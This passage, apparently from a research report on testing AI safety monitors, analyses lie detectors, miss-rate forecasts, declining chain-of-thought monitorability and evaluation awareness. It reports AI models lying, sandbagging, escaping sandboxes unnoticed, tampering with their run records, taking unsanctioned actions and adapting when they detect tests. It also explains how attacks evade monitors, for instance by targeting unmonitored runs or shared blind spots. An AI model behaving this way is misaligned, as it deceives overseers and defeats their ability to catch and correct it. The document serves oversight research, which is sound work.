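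The detectors still did much worse on types of lie that were missing from their training, with AUROC falling from 0.95 to between 0.70 and 0.75, as described earlier. Fixing how the lies were generated was evidently not enough to prevent this. The detectors carried over to lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on one kind of sandbagging, or feigned inability, worked well on another, but detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognised it. The study doesn't show whether on-policy lies helped a little, because that would require a comparison with a matching detector trained only on off-policy ones.

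The more natural data was also harder to label correctly. When an evaluator assigns a harmful task, a program can often check whether the agent did it. But nobody assigned most of these lies, so the researchers had to infer what each model believed, and GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the original labels. For example, a model playing a company spokesman may be lying, or the role may have changed what it believes. If one in ten of the answers labeled as lies is actually honest, a perfect detector will appear to miss 10% of the lies.

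By the strict definition, the lies are on-policy only for a deployment that puts the same pressure on the model. But the pressure at least stays in the transcript the detector reads, whereas in the standard test the agent's instructions are hidden from the monitor. Hopkins and colleagues also caution that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false.

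A similar collection of attacks would be hard to build. In the sandbagging settings, every model lied more than 76% of the time, so examples were plentiful. If each example in this study were instead a run of an agent that attacks in one run out of 100,000, about two would contain attacks.

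## Whether a measured trend continues past the strongest tested attacker

Suppose a developer has tested a monitor against agents at four ability levels, measured by the ratio of agent ability to monitor ability, the scale METR used for its grid. At ratios of 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 2, the monitor missed 5%, 9%, 16% and 27% of the attacks. The developer expects to have an agent with a ratio of 8 soon and wants to know what share of its attacks the monitor will miss.

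The miss rates fit a logistic curve very well. Their log-odds, ln(m / (1 − m)), are −2.94, −2.31, −1.66 and −0.99, so they rise by about 0.65 each time the ratio doubles. Two more doublings, from 2 to 8, bring the log-odds to −0.99 + 1.30 = 0.31, which is a miss rate of 1 / (1 + e^−0.31), or 58%.

The measured miss rates also fit a straight line fairly well. The best line rises by 7.3 percentage points per doubling and passes through 25.2% at a ratio of 2, so it reaches 39.8% at a ratio of 8, two doublings higher. The miss rate could also follow the logistic curve until it reaches 30%, soon after the last measurement, and then level off. Engels and colleagues found plateaus like this in their Elo-based curves.

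| Ability ratio | Measured | Logistic curve | Straight line | Levels off at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 1/2 | 9% | 9.1% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 16% | 16.1% | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 26.9% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | | 41.5% | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| 8 | | 57.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |

The curves differ by at most two points at every ratio the developer tested, but by 28 points at a ratio of 8. With about 500 independent attacks at each tested ratio, results like these would rule out the straight line at the 95% level. But no number of attacks at these four ratios could rule out the plateau, because it starts at a higher ratio than any of them.

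Sampling error adds to the forecast's uncertainty. Even if the developer knew that the logistic curve was correct, testing 100 independent attacks at each ratio would leave a 95% interval of about 36% to 77% for the miss rate at a ratio of 8.

### What the argument assumes

The extrapolation argument takes a curve measured on current models, places a future attacker on it, and reads off the miss rate. It needs an estimate of how strong the future attacker will be, and four premises:

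- The relation between strength and miss rate keeps its form beyond the strongest tested attacker.
- The monitor still sees the same evidence.
- Models behave in tests as they do in use.
- The monitor and the attacker do not come to share blind spots.

Test attacks can differ from real ones even when the attackers are equally capable. If the resulting error is the same size at every level of ability, it shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. But if one of these four premises fails, the slope changes or the trend stops beyond the strongest tested attacker, where the developer has no data.

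Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### A trend that held for one kind of lie

The measured trend can change form if stronger attackers also misbehave in a different way. For example, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, then on models they had trained to lie.

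In the first part, they told the models to lie. They chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under neutral instructions, then asked them again with one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. The four detectors worked as follows:

- **Reasoning judge.** GPT-5.5 Pro read the reasoning trace and the answer, but not the instructions, and rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counted as a lie.
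- **Apollo probe.** This is the deception probe from Apollo Research, which reads the model's activations during the answer.
- **Did-You-Lie probe.** The researchers asked the model whether it had just lied, and the probe read its activations at the "yes" or "no".
- **Unrelated-questions classifier.** The model answered 50 yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with the lie, and the classifier looked for patterns in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

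Cooney and colleagues scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing scores 0.5. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. A developer with only these results might forecast that lies will get easier to detect as models improve.

In the second part, the researchers trained 13 model organisms, models with a deliberate and known flaw, from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each had a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or doing badly at mathematics questions in English, which it reasoned about openly in its trace but denied in its answers. To train each one, the researchers collected responses from a model given instructions describing the behaviour, had another model edit them lightly, and fine-tuned on the edited responses without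 the instructions.

A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it or may repeat it by reflex, so it is not necessarily lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For their own models, they kept only runs in which the trace clearly showed the belief. They also tested some of these models on new tasks where the belief mattered indirectly. The models that underperformed at mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions.

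The three detectors that don't read reasoning did much worse on the trained lies than on prompted lies by the same base models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

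The balanced accuracies are medians. The reasoning judge still scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly an artefact. They selected lies that were visible in the reasoning trace, which favours a detector that reads the trace. They also never told any model to hide its lies from the judge.

Some of the fall comes from the threshold, which the researchers set on ordinary responses. With an AUROC of 0.75, the Apollo probe could still partly separate lies from honest answers, but a developer would need labelled examples of the new lies to move the threshold. Small errors in setting thresholds can also have large effects. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code released with the original Apollo probe, the share of lies it caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

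The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers produced one of the hidden behaviours with instructions instead of training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still performed close to chance, so they probably couldn't detect that kind of behaviour at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its decline. None of this was visible in the upward trends across the 31 models.

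Cooney and colleagues measured the trend only on prompted lies, and their trained models were all the same size and closely related, so the study does not show that trained lies get harder to detect as models become more capable. Detection of trained lies might improve with capability at the same rate, from a much lower starting point. The models also lied in answers to questions, which is much simpler than concealing an attack over a long task. But a developer that extended the prompted trend to a model that learned to lie in training would have expected balanced accuracy above 0.8 and got between 0.50 and 0.65.

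### Evidence that may disappear

A curve measured with reasoning traces is useful only as long as agents write down the reasoning that matters. AISI has been tracking this in its pre-release tests of new models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening "faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures.

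AISI first measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was an estimated six minutes. An agent that can think more without writing can also plan more without the plan appearing in its trace, although it may still write out its working when allowed to.

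AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but still struggled to do it throughout traces tens of thousands of words long. AISI tested only models it had explicitly told to do this, and there are no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for a newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it has not named. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

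Like METR's rate of undetected success, these figures depend on how often the agent succeeds as well as how often the monitor misses it, so the rise from 15% to 45% is not necessarily a rise in the miss rate. If the monitor missed half the escapes in each case, a rise in the escape rate from 30% to 90% would produce the same change. The figures also exclude refusals. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

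OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two similar properties: a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and its ability to control what it writes when it reasons. Models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text, and some architecture changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over written reasoning. Developers use all these methods to make models more capable, so there is some reason to expect monitorability to keep declining. OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that they point to models becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning.

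Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI has acknowledged a decrease in monitorability for Astra, but *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, argues that the company plays down the size of the decrease. Astra's agents sometimes tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, but their reasoning stayed transparent when they did, and METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in altering its reasoning.

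How much losing the trace would matter depends on what else the transcript contains. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as monitors that had to answer without reasoning first. In one sabotage test, at a false alarm rate of 1.5%, both caught 99% of attacks when they could read the agent's trace and actions. With actions alone, GPT-5.5 caught 56% and Astra 54%. If the traces in that test no longer contained anything useful, the miss rate could rise from 1% to about 45% even if the ability ratio stayed the same.

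That test also shows that a better model isn't always a better monitor. Astra averaged 19.5 points more than GPT-5.5 across all 37 sets of tasks, but it was no better at spotting this kind of sabotage from actions. On another detection task, Astra caught 73% of cases, while GPT-5.5 caught 18%. Deployed monitors can usually reason before answering, so the gap between these two models might be different in practice.

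If the evidence disappears from the transcript, a better monitor can't recover it. By Xu's inequality, if the total variation distance between harmful and harmless transcripts fell from 0.95 to 0.60, the lowest possible miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate would rise from 0% to 35%.

The biggest change would be a switch to latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its internal state instead of in text. A trend measured on written reasoning could not be extended to such models. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI and based on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review, concludes that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to weaken without effective intervention. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning, and about whether monitoring a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm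 if it did.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of that work, reports that current oversight methods largely work well on today's models. But it also lists more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and warns that some of this degradation could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties involved.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The stage needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to evade a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three model organisms tested, whose traces had become less useful, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. Nobody has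 shown that this works on a model that can already plan for half an hour without writing out its reasoning, but a developer that adopted it would have another reason not to assume that the old trend will continue unchanged.

### Models that recognise the test

A measured trend can also change because models increasingly notice that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI says its newer models can also often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

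A model can consider whether it is being tested without reaching the right answer or acting on it. Anthropic tries to measure the effect of evaluation awareness on a model's choices. It uses interpretability tools to read the model's internal states, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the published shares of audit transcripts that reached that score: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

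cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. The question has already caused a disagreement about real results. After Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in an AISI evaluation, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being evaluated.

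An agent's belief that an attack is only an exercise could raise or lower the measured miss rate. The agent might not bother to hide the attack well, which would make it easier to catch than a real attacker. Or it might treat the exercise as a contest and hide the attack more carefully than it would in real use. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, so at least some of the evidence in a transcript depends on what the agent believes about who is watching.

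Test awareness can distort a trend if it becomes more common, even if the size of its effect stays the same. In the following hypothetical example, the monitor misses half as many attacks when the agent recognises the test.

| Agent | Miss rate when it doesn't recognise the test | Share of test runs in which it does | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 10% | 20% | 9% |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 15% |
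| Newest | 40% | 90% | 22% |

The miss rate that matters doubles with each agent, but the measured rate rises by only six or seven points. Extending the measured rates in a straight line gives a little under 30% for the next agent, whereas another doubling would bring the rate that matters to 80%. If awareness made agents hide their attacks better, the measured rates would be too high instead, and the rise would look steeper than it was.

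Analysing only the runs in which the agent showed no sign of suspecting a test would leave little data for a model like Mythos 5.2, which considered the possibility in 96% of runs. Only about 20 of 500 runs would remain. Those runs might also be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter or easier, and the agent may have recognised the test without writing so. Evaluators would learn more by varying the clues at random, so that some test environments are more realistic than others, and comparing the miss rates. Even the most realistic version can only approach the conditions of real use, and a more capable model may need fewer clues to recognise a test.

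### Blind spots that the monitor and the agent share

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor may have learned much the same things as the agent, from much the same data. If a model doesn't recognise an action as harmful, a monitor built from that model may not recognise it either. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators working inside AI companies to check separately whether monitors would detect a rogue deployment and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted.

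An ability ratio doesn't account for this problem. If a developer always upgrades its agent and its monitor to the same new model, the two share more blind spots than any other pairing would. But the ratio stays at 1, and the curve in the opening example would predict a miss rate of 16% for every generation.

The Mythos 5 incident is a possible case, because the monitor that accepted the model's mistaken reasoning was a version of Claude. But a monitor from any company might have accepted the same reasoning. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle this.

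Evaluators could look for shared blind spots in a grid that includes models from several developers. Suppose the monitors of companies A and B read attacks by the agents of both companies:

| | A's monitor misses | B's monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent | 18% | 11% |
| B's agent | 9% | 14% |

The 18% alone does not show that A's agent and monitor share blind spots, because A's agent may be better at concealment or A's monitor may be weaker. The average is 16% for the two same-company pairs and 10% for the two mixed pairs. Each agent and each monitor appears once in each average, so their overall strengths roughly cancel, and the six-point difference is evidence of shared blind spots. Evaluators could repeat the comparison across several generations of models to see whether the difference is growing.

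The difference could also shrink because the mixed pairs got worse. Developers train their models on overlapping data, and sometimes on text written by one another's models. If this gave all models the same blind spots, the mixed pairs would do as badly as the same-company pairs, and the difference would fall to zero.

Adding a second monitor doesn't help much when it shares the first one's blind spots. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. If 8% of attacks fall into a shared blind spot and each monitor independently misses another 2%, about 8% get past both.

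The worst case is a blind spot that the evaluators' own tools share, because a test can include an attack only if somebody knows that it is an attack. Cooney and colleagues faced a version of this problem. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so they could use only models whose lies were detectable in at least one setting. Evaluators of agent monitors likewise can't assign a kind of harm that neither they nor their models have recognised.

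### Short forecasts, scored at each new model

A developer might reply that it only needs to forecast the miss rate for the next model, not for several generations ahead. It can test that model when it arrives, compare the result with the forecast, and refit the curve. A wrong assumption would then show up as a wrong forecast while the error was still small.

In the opening example, the three curves are 28 points apart at a ratio of 8, but less than 12 points apart at a ratio of 4. Suppose the developer writes down all three forecasts, then tests an agent with a ratio of 4 and finds that the monitor misses 66 of 200 independent attacks. That result is about 21 times as likely under the straight line as under the logistic curve, so the developer can largely discard the logistic curve's forecast of 58% for a ratio of 8. The result is only 1.5 times as likely under the straight line as under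 the plateau, so the developer can't choose between those two until it tests the next model.

Evaluators already correct forecasts of ability in this way. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete was doubling about every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and almost exhausted the test tasks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Over three months, it grows 1.3-fold or 1.6-fold, so a developer using the wrong estimate would have been much less wrong about the next model than about one a year away.

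Forecasts of reasoning without writing were further off. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 predicted that models' time horizons would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from the same researchers, concludes that Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This one new model was enough to show that the trend was wrong by more than three years.

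Astra's ability was also difficult to measure. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the tests contained too few problems that it couldn't solve. A standard fit to 31 of the sets estimated its ability at 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets on which its performance hardly varied gave nine minutes. One reader questioned the basis for assuming total failure, and the researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku. A developer plotting miss rate against this ability could therefore place Astra at very different points on the curve, depending on which fit it chose.

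The method also works only if the next model is a short step away. In AISI's mathematics tests, the limit rose from about six minutes to about 40 from one model to the next, which is 2.7 doublings. If the ability ratio in the opening example rose by as much, the developer would go almost directly from a ratio of 2 to 13, without a result at 4 as a warning.

Building a track record also takes time. Suppose a developer publishes an 80% interval for each new model's miss rate, and the first five results all fall inside. This would happen 33% of the time if the intervals were accurate, and 8% of the time if they covered only 60% of results. Five successes are therefore mild evidence that the method works, and collecting them may take several years.

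Scoring forecasts cannot reveal some errors, because the developer checks each forecast against another test. If agents recognise both tests, or if the attacks in both miss the same blind spot in the monitor, the forecast and the result can agree closely and both be wrong about real use. Recorded incidents provide a partly independent check, but which incidents are recorded depends partly on what the monitor flags.

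## What decisions a test result can support

A developer needs more than an accurate miss rate to decide whether to deploy an agent. The decision also depends on how often the agent attacks, how much harm one attack can do, and whether the developer can still prevent that harm after the monitor flags the attack.

The former OpenAI monitor that AISI tested missed 0.2% of attacks from plain instructions and 23% of edited transcripts. If an agent makes three attempts and the monitor catches or misses each one independently, the chance of catching all three is 99.4% (0.998³) at the lower miss rate and 46% (0.77³) at the higher one.

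A developer needs to catch every attempt if one undetected success would do permanent damage. If the developer can repair the damage and would shut the agent down after one flag, it only needs to catch one of the three attempts. Even at the higher miss rate of 23%, the chance of missing all three is 0.23³, or 1.2%. The same test result could therefore rule out one deployment and support another.

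### When misses are correlated

Attempts by the same agent are unlikely to be independent. In tests by Griffin and colleagues, after 150 proposed edits per transcript, the monitor missed 74.1% of attacks on one harmful task, 45.0% on another, 1.6% on a third and none on two more, an average of 24.1%. Suppose an agent picks one of these five tasks at random and attempts it three times. If misses are independent within a task, the monitor has about a 10% chance of missing all three attempts. Applying the average miss rate to each attempt would give only 1.4%.

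| How the three attempts are spread | Monitor catches all three | Monitor misses all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with the average miss rate | 44% | 1.4% |
| All on one randomly chosen task | 63% | 10% |
| All on the task with the highest miss rate | 2% | 41% |

The first two rows have the same average miss rate, but the chance of missing every attempt is seven times as high in the second. Correlation helps a developer that needs to catch every attempt, but hurts one that relies on catching a later attempt after a miss. The last row describes an agent that knows which task the monitor handles worst. Each task's rate comes from only about 20 transcripts, so the percentages are uncertain.

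### From a miss rate to an amount of risk

The expected number of undetected attacks is N × a × m, where N is the number of runs, a is the share of runs in which the agent attacks, and m is the miss rate. A developer can count N and estimate m, but it usually knows very little about a. It can instead calculate how small a would have to be to keep undetected attacks at an acceptable level. If it expects ten million runs a year and accepts an average of one undetected attack a year, a must be at most 1 in 20,000 when the miss rate is 0.2%, and at most 1 in 2.3 million when it is 23%.

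By the 3/n rule, the developer would need about 60,000 clean runs in one case and 6.9 million in the other to show that attacks are that rare. It would also have to check those runs with something more reliable than the monitor. A developer could still deploy an agent despite a high miss rate, but it would need much stronger evidence that the agent won't attack.

The same quantities help the developer choose a threshold. For monitor A in the earlier hypothetical example, a lower threshold cut the miss rate from 40% to 20% and raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%. Suppose one run in 100,000 contains an attack and each review costs $50. For every 100,000 runs, the lower threshold adds about 4,000 reviews, which cost $200,000, and catches an average of 0.2 more attacks. The lower threshold is worth the money if an undetected attack would cost more than $1 million.

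This assumes that reviewers recognise an attack when they see one. At the lower threshold, they would read about 5,000 false alarms for every attack, so some would probably dismiss a real attack.

### Coverage, tampering and human review

METR's framework for assessing monitoring, which Griffin and colleagues quote, has four questions:

- **Coverage:** which agents do the monitors watch?
- **Vulnerabilities:** can agents break the monitoring system?
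- **Monitor evasion:** can agents hide attacks from the monitors?
- **Human evasion:** can agents get attacks past human reviewers, even after a flag?

A miss rate measures only how well attacks can be hidden from monitors. Rein and Kaufman mainly examined coverage and vulnerabilities in their exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that the evaluators estimated 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%.

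If the monitor reads a share v of runs and misses a share m of the attacks in them, and reviewers recognise a share e of flagged attacks, the chance of catching an attack is v × (1 − m) × e. The table shows this chance for those three levels of coverage and the two miss rates, assuming reviewers recognise every flagged attack.

| Coverage | Attacks caught, 0.2% miss rate | Attacks caught, 23% miss rate |
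|---|---|---|
| 75% | 74.9% | 57.8% |
| 94% | 93.8% | 72.4% |
| 99.2% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

At 75% coverage, a developer gains more by extending a good monitor to the remaining traffic than by making it perfect. The calculation also assumes that attacks are spread evenly over the traffic. An agent that could tell which of its runs had no monitor might attack only in those runs, which would make the monitor's miss rate irrelevant. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but according to Constantin, the evaluators had not checked this.

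Even when a monitor tests well, human review can also lower the overall catch rate. If reviewers recognise 80% of flagged attacks, coverage of 99.2% and a miss rate of 0.2% give a catch rate of only 79%. Griffin and colleagues list a related open problem, which is whether a flagged transcript contains enough evidence to justify an intervention.

### Choosing between monitors

Choosing between two monitors demands the least from a test, because it often doesn't require an accurate miss rate for either. Both monitors should be tested on the same attacks at the same false alarm rate, so that the comparison rests on the attacks that one catches and the other misses.

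Suppose the old monitor misses 20 of 200 independent attacks and the new one misses 12 of the same 200. If they share 10 of those misses, then 10 attacks got past only the old monitor and 2 got past only the new one. Two equally good monitors would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they share only 2 misses, the split is 18 to 10, and equally good monitors would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Only the first case is good evidence that the new monitor is better. Readers can't tell which case applies if the developer publishes only the two miss rates.

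### Finding faults to fix

If a test is meant to find faults, even a single realistic attack that the monitor misses is useful. The developer still has to learn why the monitor missed it, repair the monitor, and check the repair on attacks the red team didn't use to find the fault.

Some faults in a monitor don't appear in its miss rate. Apollo Research's test of Anthropic's auto mode raised questions about the design of any blocking monitor, such as whether it should block an agent when the agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early can stop harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

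OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI used this kind of testing to decide whether to restore access to a model. The model, built for very long tasks, had misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI had paused access to it. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows the whole run instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

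That evidence can support a limited decision about one model under continued monitoring. The severity of the misses mattered as well as their number, and an ordinary miss rate doesn't account for severity. But the tests came from incidents OpenAI already knew about, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same actions in the replay. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that evidence comes partly from the safeguards themselves.

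Counting faults can also give a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose two red teams work separately and find 12 and 10 faults, with 6 in common, so they have found 16 different faults between them. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all faults, there are 20 in all, and four are still undiscovered. That estimate is probably too low, because some faults are easier to find than others. Both teams will find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

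### Claiming that a future model would be caught

The hardest claim to support with a test is that a monitor would catch a model that doesn't exist yet. To support it, the developer needs an accurate miss rate, an argument that the attacks are legitimate, and a reason to think the trend continues past the strongest attacker tested. An error in any of these can make the claim false.

Developers are starting to put such arguments in writing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI treats that as a goal it has not reached, because models behave in more complex ways with each new level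 of capability. A miss rate could support one step of a safety case, but the other steps would need their own evidence.

A developer can often avoid forecasting a new model's ability by postponing the decision about how much access to give it. The developer can finish the model, give it little access, test the monitor against it, and extend access if the results are good. This still leaves the problem of staged attacks, and the developer has to trust its safeguards during the first period of limited use, before it has results.

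### What developers publish

OpenAI's October 2026 account of its internal monitoring adds two stages, an automated investigation and a human response, to the probes, reviewer and investigative agent described earlier. The company evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists internal monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits among its methods and gives the limits of each.

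Audits of real traffic avoid the problems of staged attacks, but they are a weak check on rare attacks. Suppose auditors read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the monitor passed and find no harm in any of them. Up to about 0.3% of the passed transcripts could still contain harm, which is 30,000 out of ten million. Auditors can do better by searching where harm is most likely, but the result then no longer gives the rate of harm across all traffic.

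Griffin and colleagues point to recent tests with staged attacks in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon (October), and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November). The companies use different methods. Griffin and colleagues cite the Opus 5.5 card as an earlier use of reinforcement learning against monitors, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra as an example of attacks made by prompting. Miss rates depend heavily on the attacks, so figures from different cards aren't directly comparable.

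*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published enough for outsiders to assess how well their offline monitoring works. Offline monitoring reviews an agent's actions after it has taken them. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. If the monitor flags 95% of attacks, the filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive, only 68% of attacks lead to a response.

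OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is little help if employees notice only obvious cases. Suppose 20 of 100 harmful transcripts are obvious and employees report 15 of them. A monitor that flags those 15 and misses all 80 subtle cases would pass this check despite missing at least 80% of the harmful transcripts.

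GovAI recommends that companies report:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- the share of synthetic attacks that the whole pipeline sends to human review;
- the share of those that reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also recommends making synthetic attacks similar to plausible real ones, because otherwise the shares of them that reach and pass human review aren't informative. Time to detection should be measured separately from the miss rate, because a late flag doesn't count as a miss. If an attack takes an hour and detection takes a day, the flag can help the developer repair the damage but not prevent it.

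### Claims for outside evaluators to test

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators with employee-like access try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. For monitoring, monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six claims. The first three are that monitors run in every internal deployment context, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. The proposal covers whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately, but not sandboxes or other ways of limiting the damage.

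Claims this absolute are easy to refute. A coverage estimate of 75% to 94% would refute the claim that monitors run everywhere. One realistic attack that the monitor misses would refute the claim about detecting a rogue deployment, but catching every test attack wouldn't prove it. Evaluators could make this second claim more useful by adding a maximum miss rate and describing the attacker.

Outside evaluators have begun this work at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside the company for four months. One of their four subjects is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second monitor assessment by METR, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall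 short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

### How large a safety margin should be

A safety margin is the difference between the miss rate a developer has measured and the highest miss rate it can accept. The developer should work out that limit before the test, since it is tempting to relax the standard after a bad result. It should then compare the limit with the upper end of the interval around the measured rate. If the measured rate is 23.0% and the interval reaches 36.8%, a developer that can accept 60% has room for some error, but one that can accept only 30% doesn't.

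The interval covers only sampling error, so the margin also has to allow for attacks nobody has tried. That allowance may need to be large. If a developer had tested the former OpenAI monitor with only the two older sets of instructions and multiplied the upper limit of 1.9% by ten, it would have planned for 19%. The strongest attack achieved more than that.

Multiplying the miss rate also fails when the rate is already high, because five times 23% is more than 100%. Multiplying the odds of a miss instead keeps the result below 100%. A 23% miss rate has odds of 0.23 to 0.77, and five times those odds corresponds to a miss rate of 60%. The factor of five is still a guess, because no published evidence establishes the right multiple for a more capable attacker.

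Sometimes a developer can restrict what the agent can reach enough that the harm would be acceptable even if the monitor missed every attack. The decision then doesn't depend on the miss rate, so the developer doesn't have to guess it.

### When a result expires

A test result applies to a particular agent, monitor and set of permissions. AISI suggests retesting models when they exceed the previous state of the art, when developers make significant changes such as adding tools or lengthening the context, and when outside developments increase what a model can do. For monitor tests, the following changes should void the result until the developer repeats the relevant part of the test.

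| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
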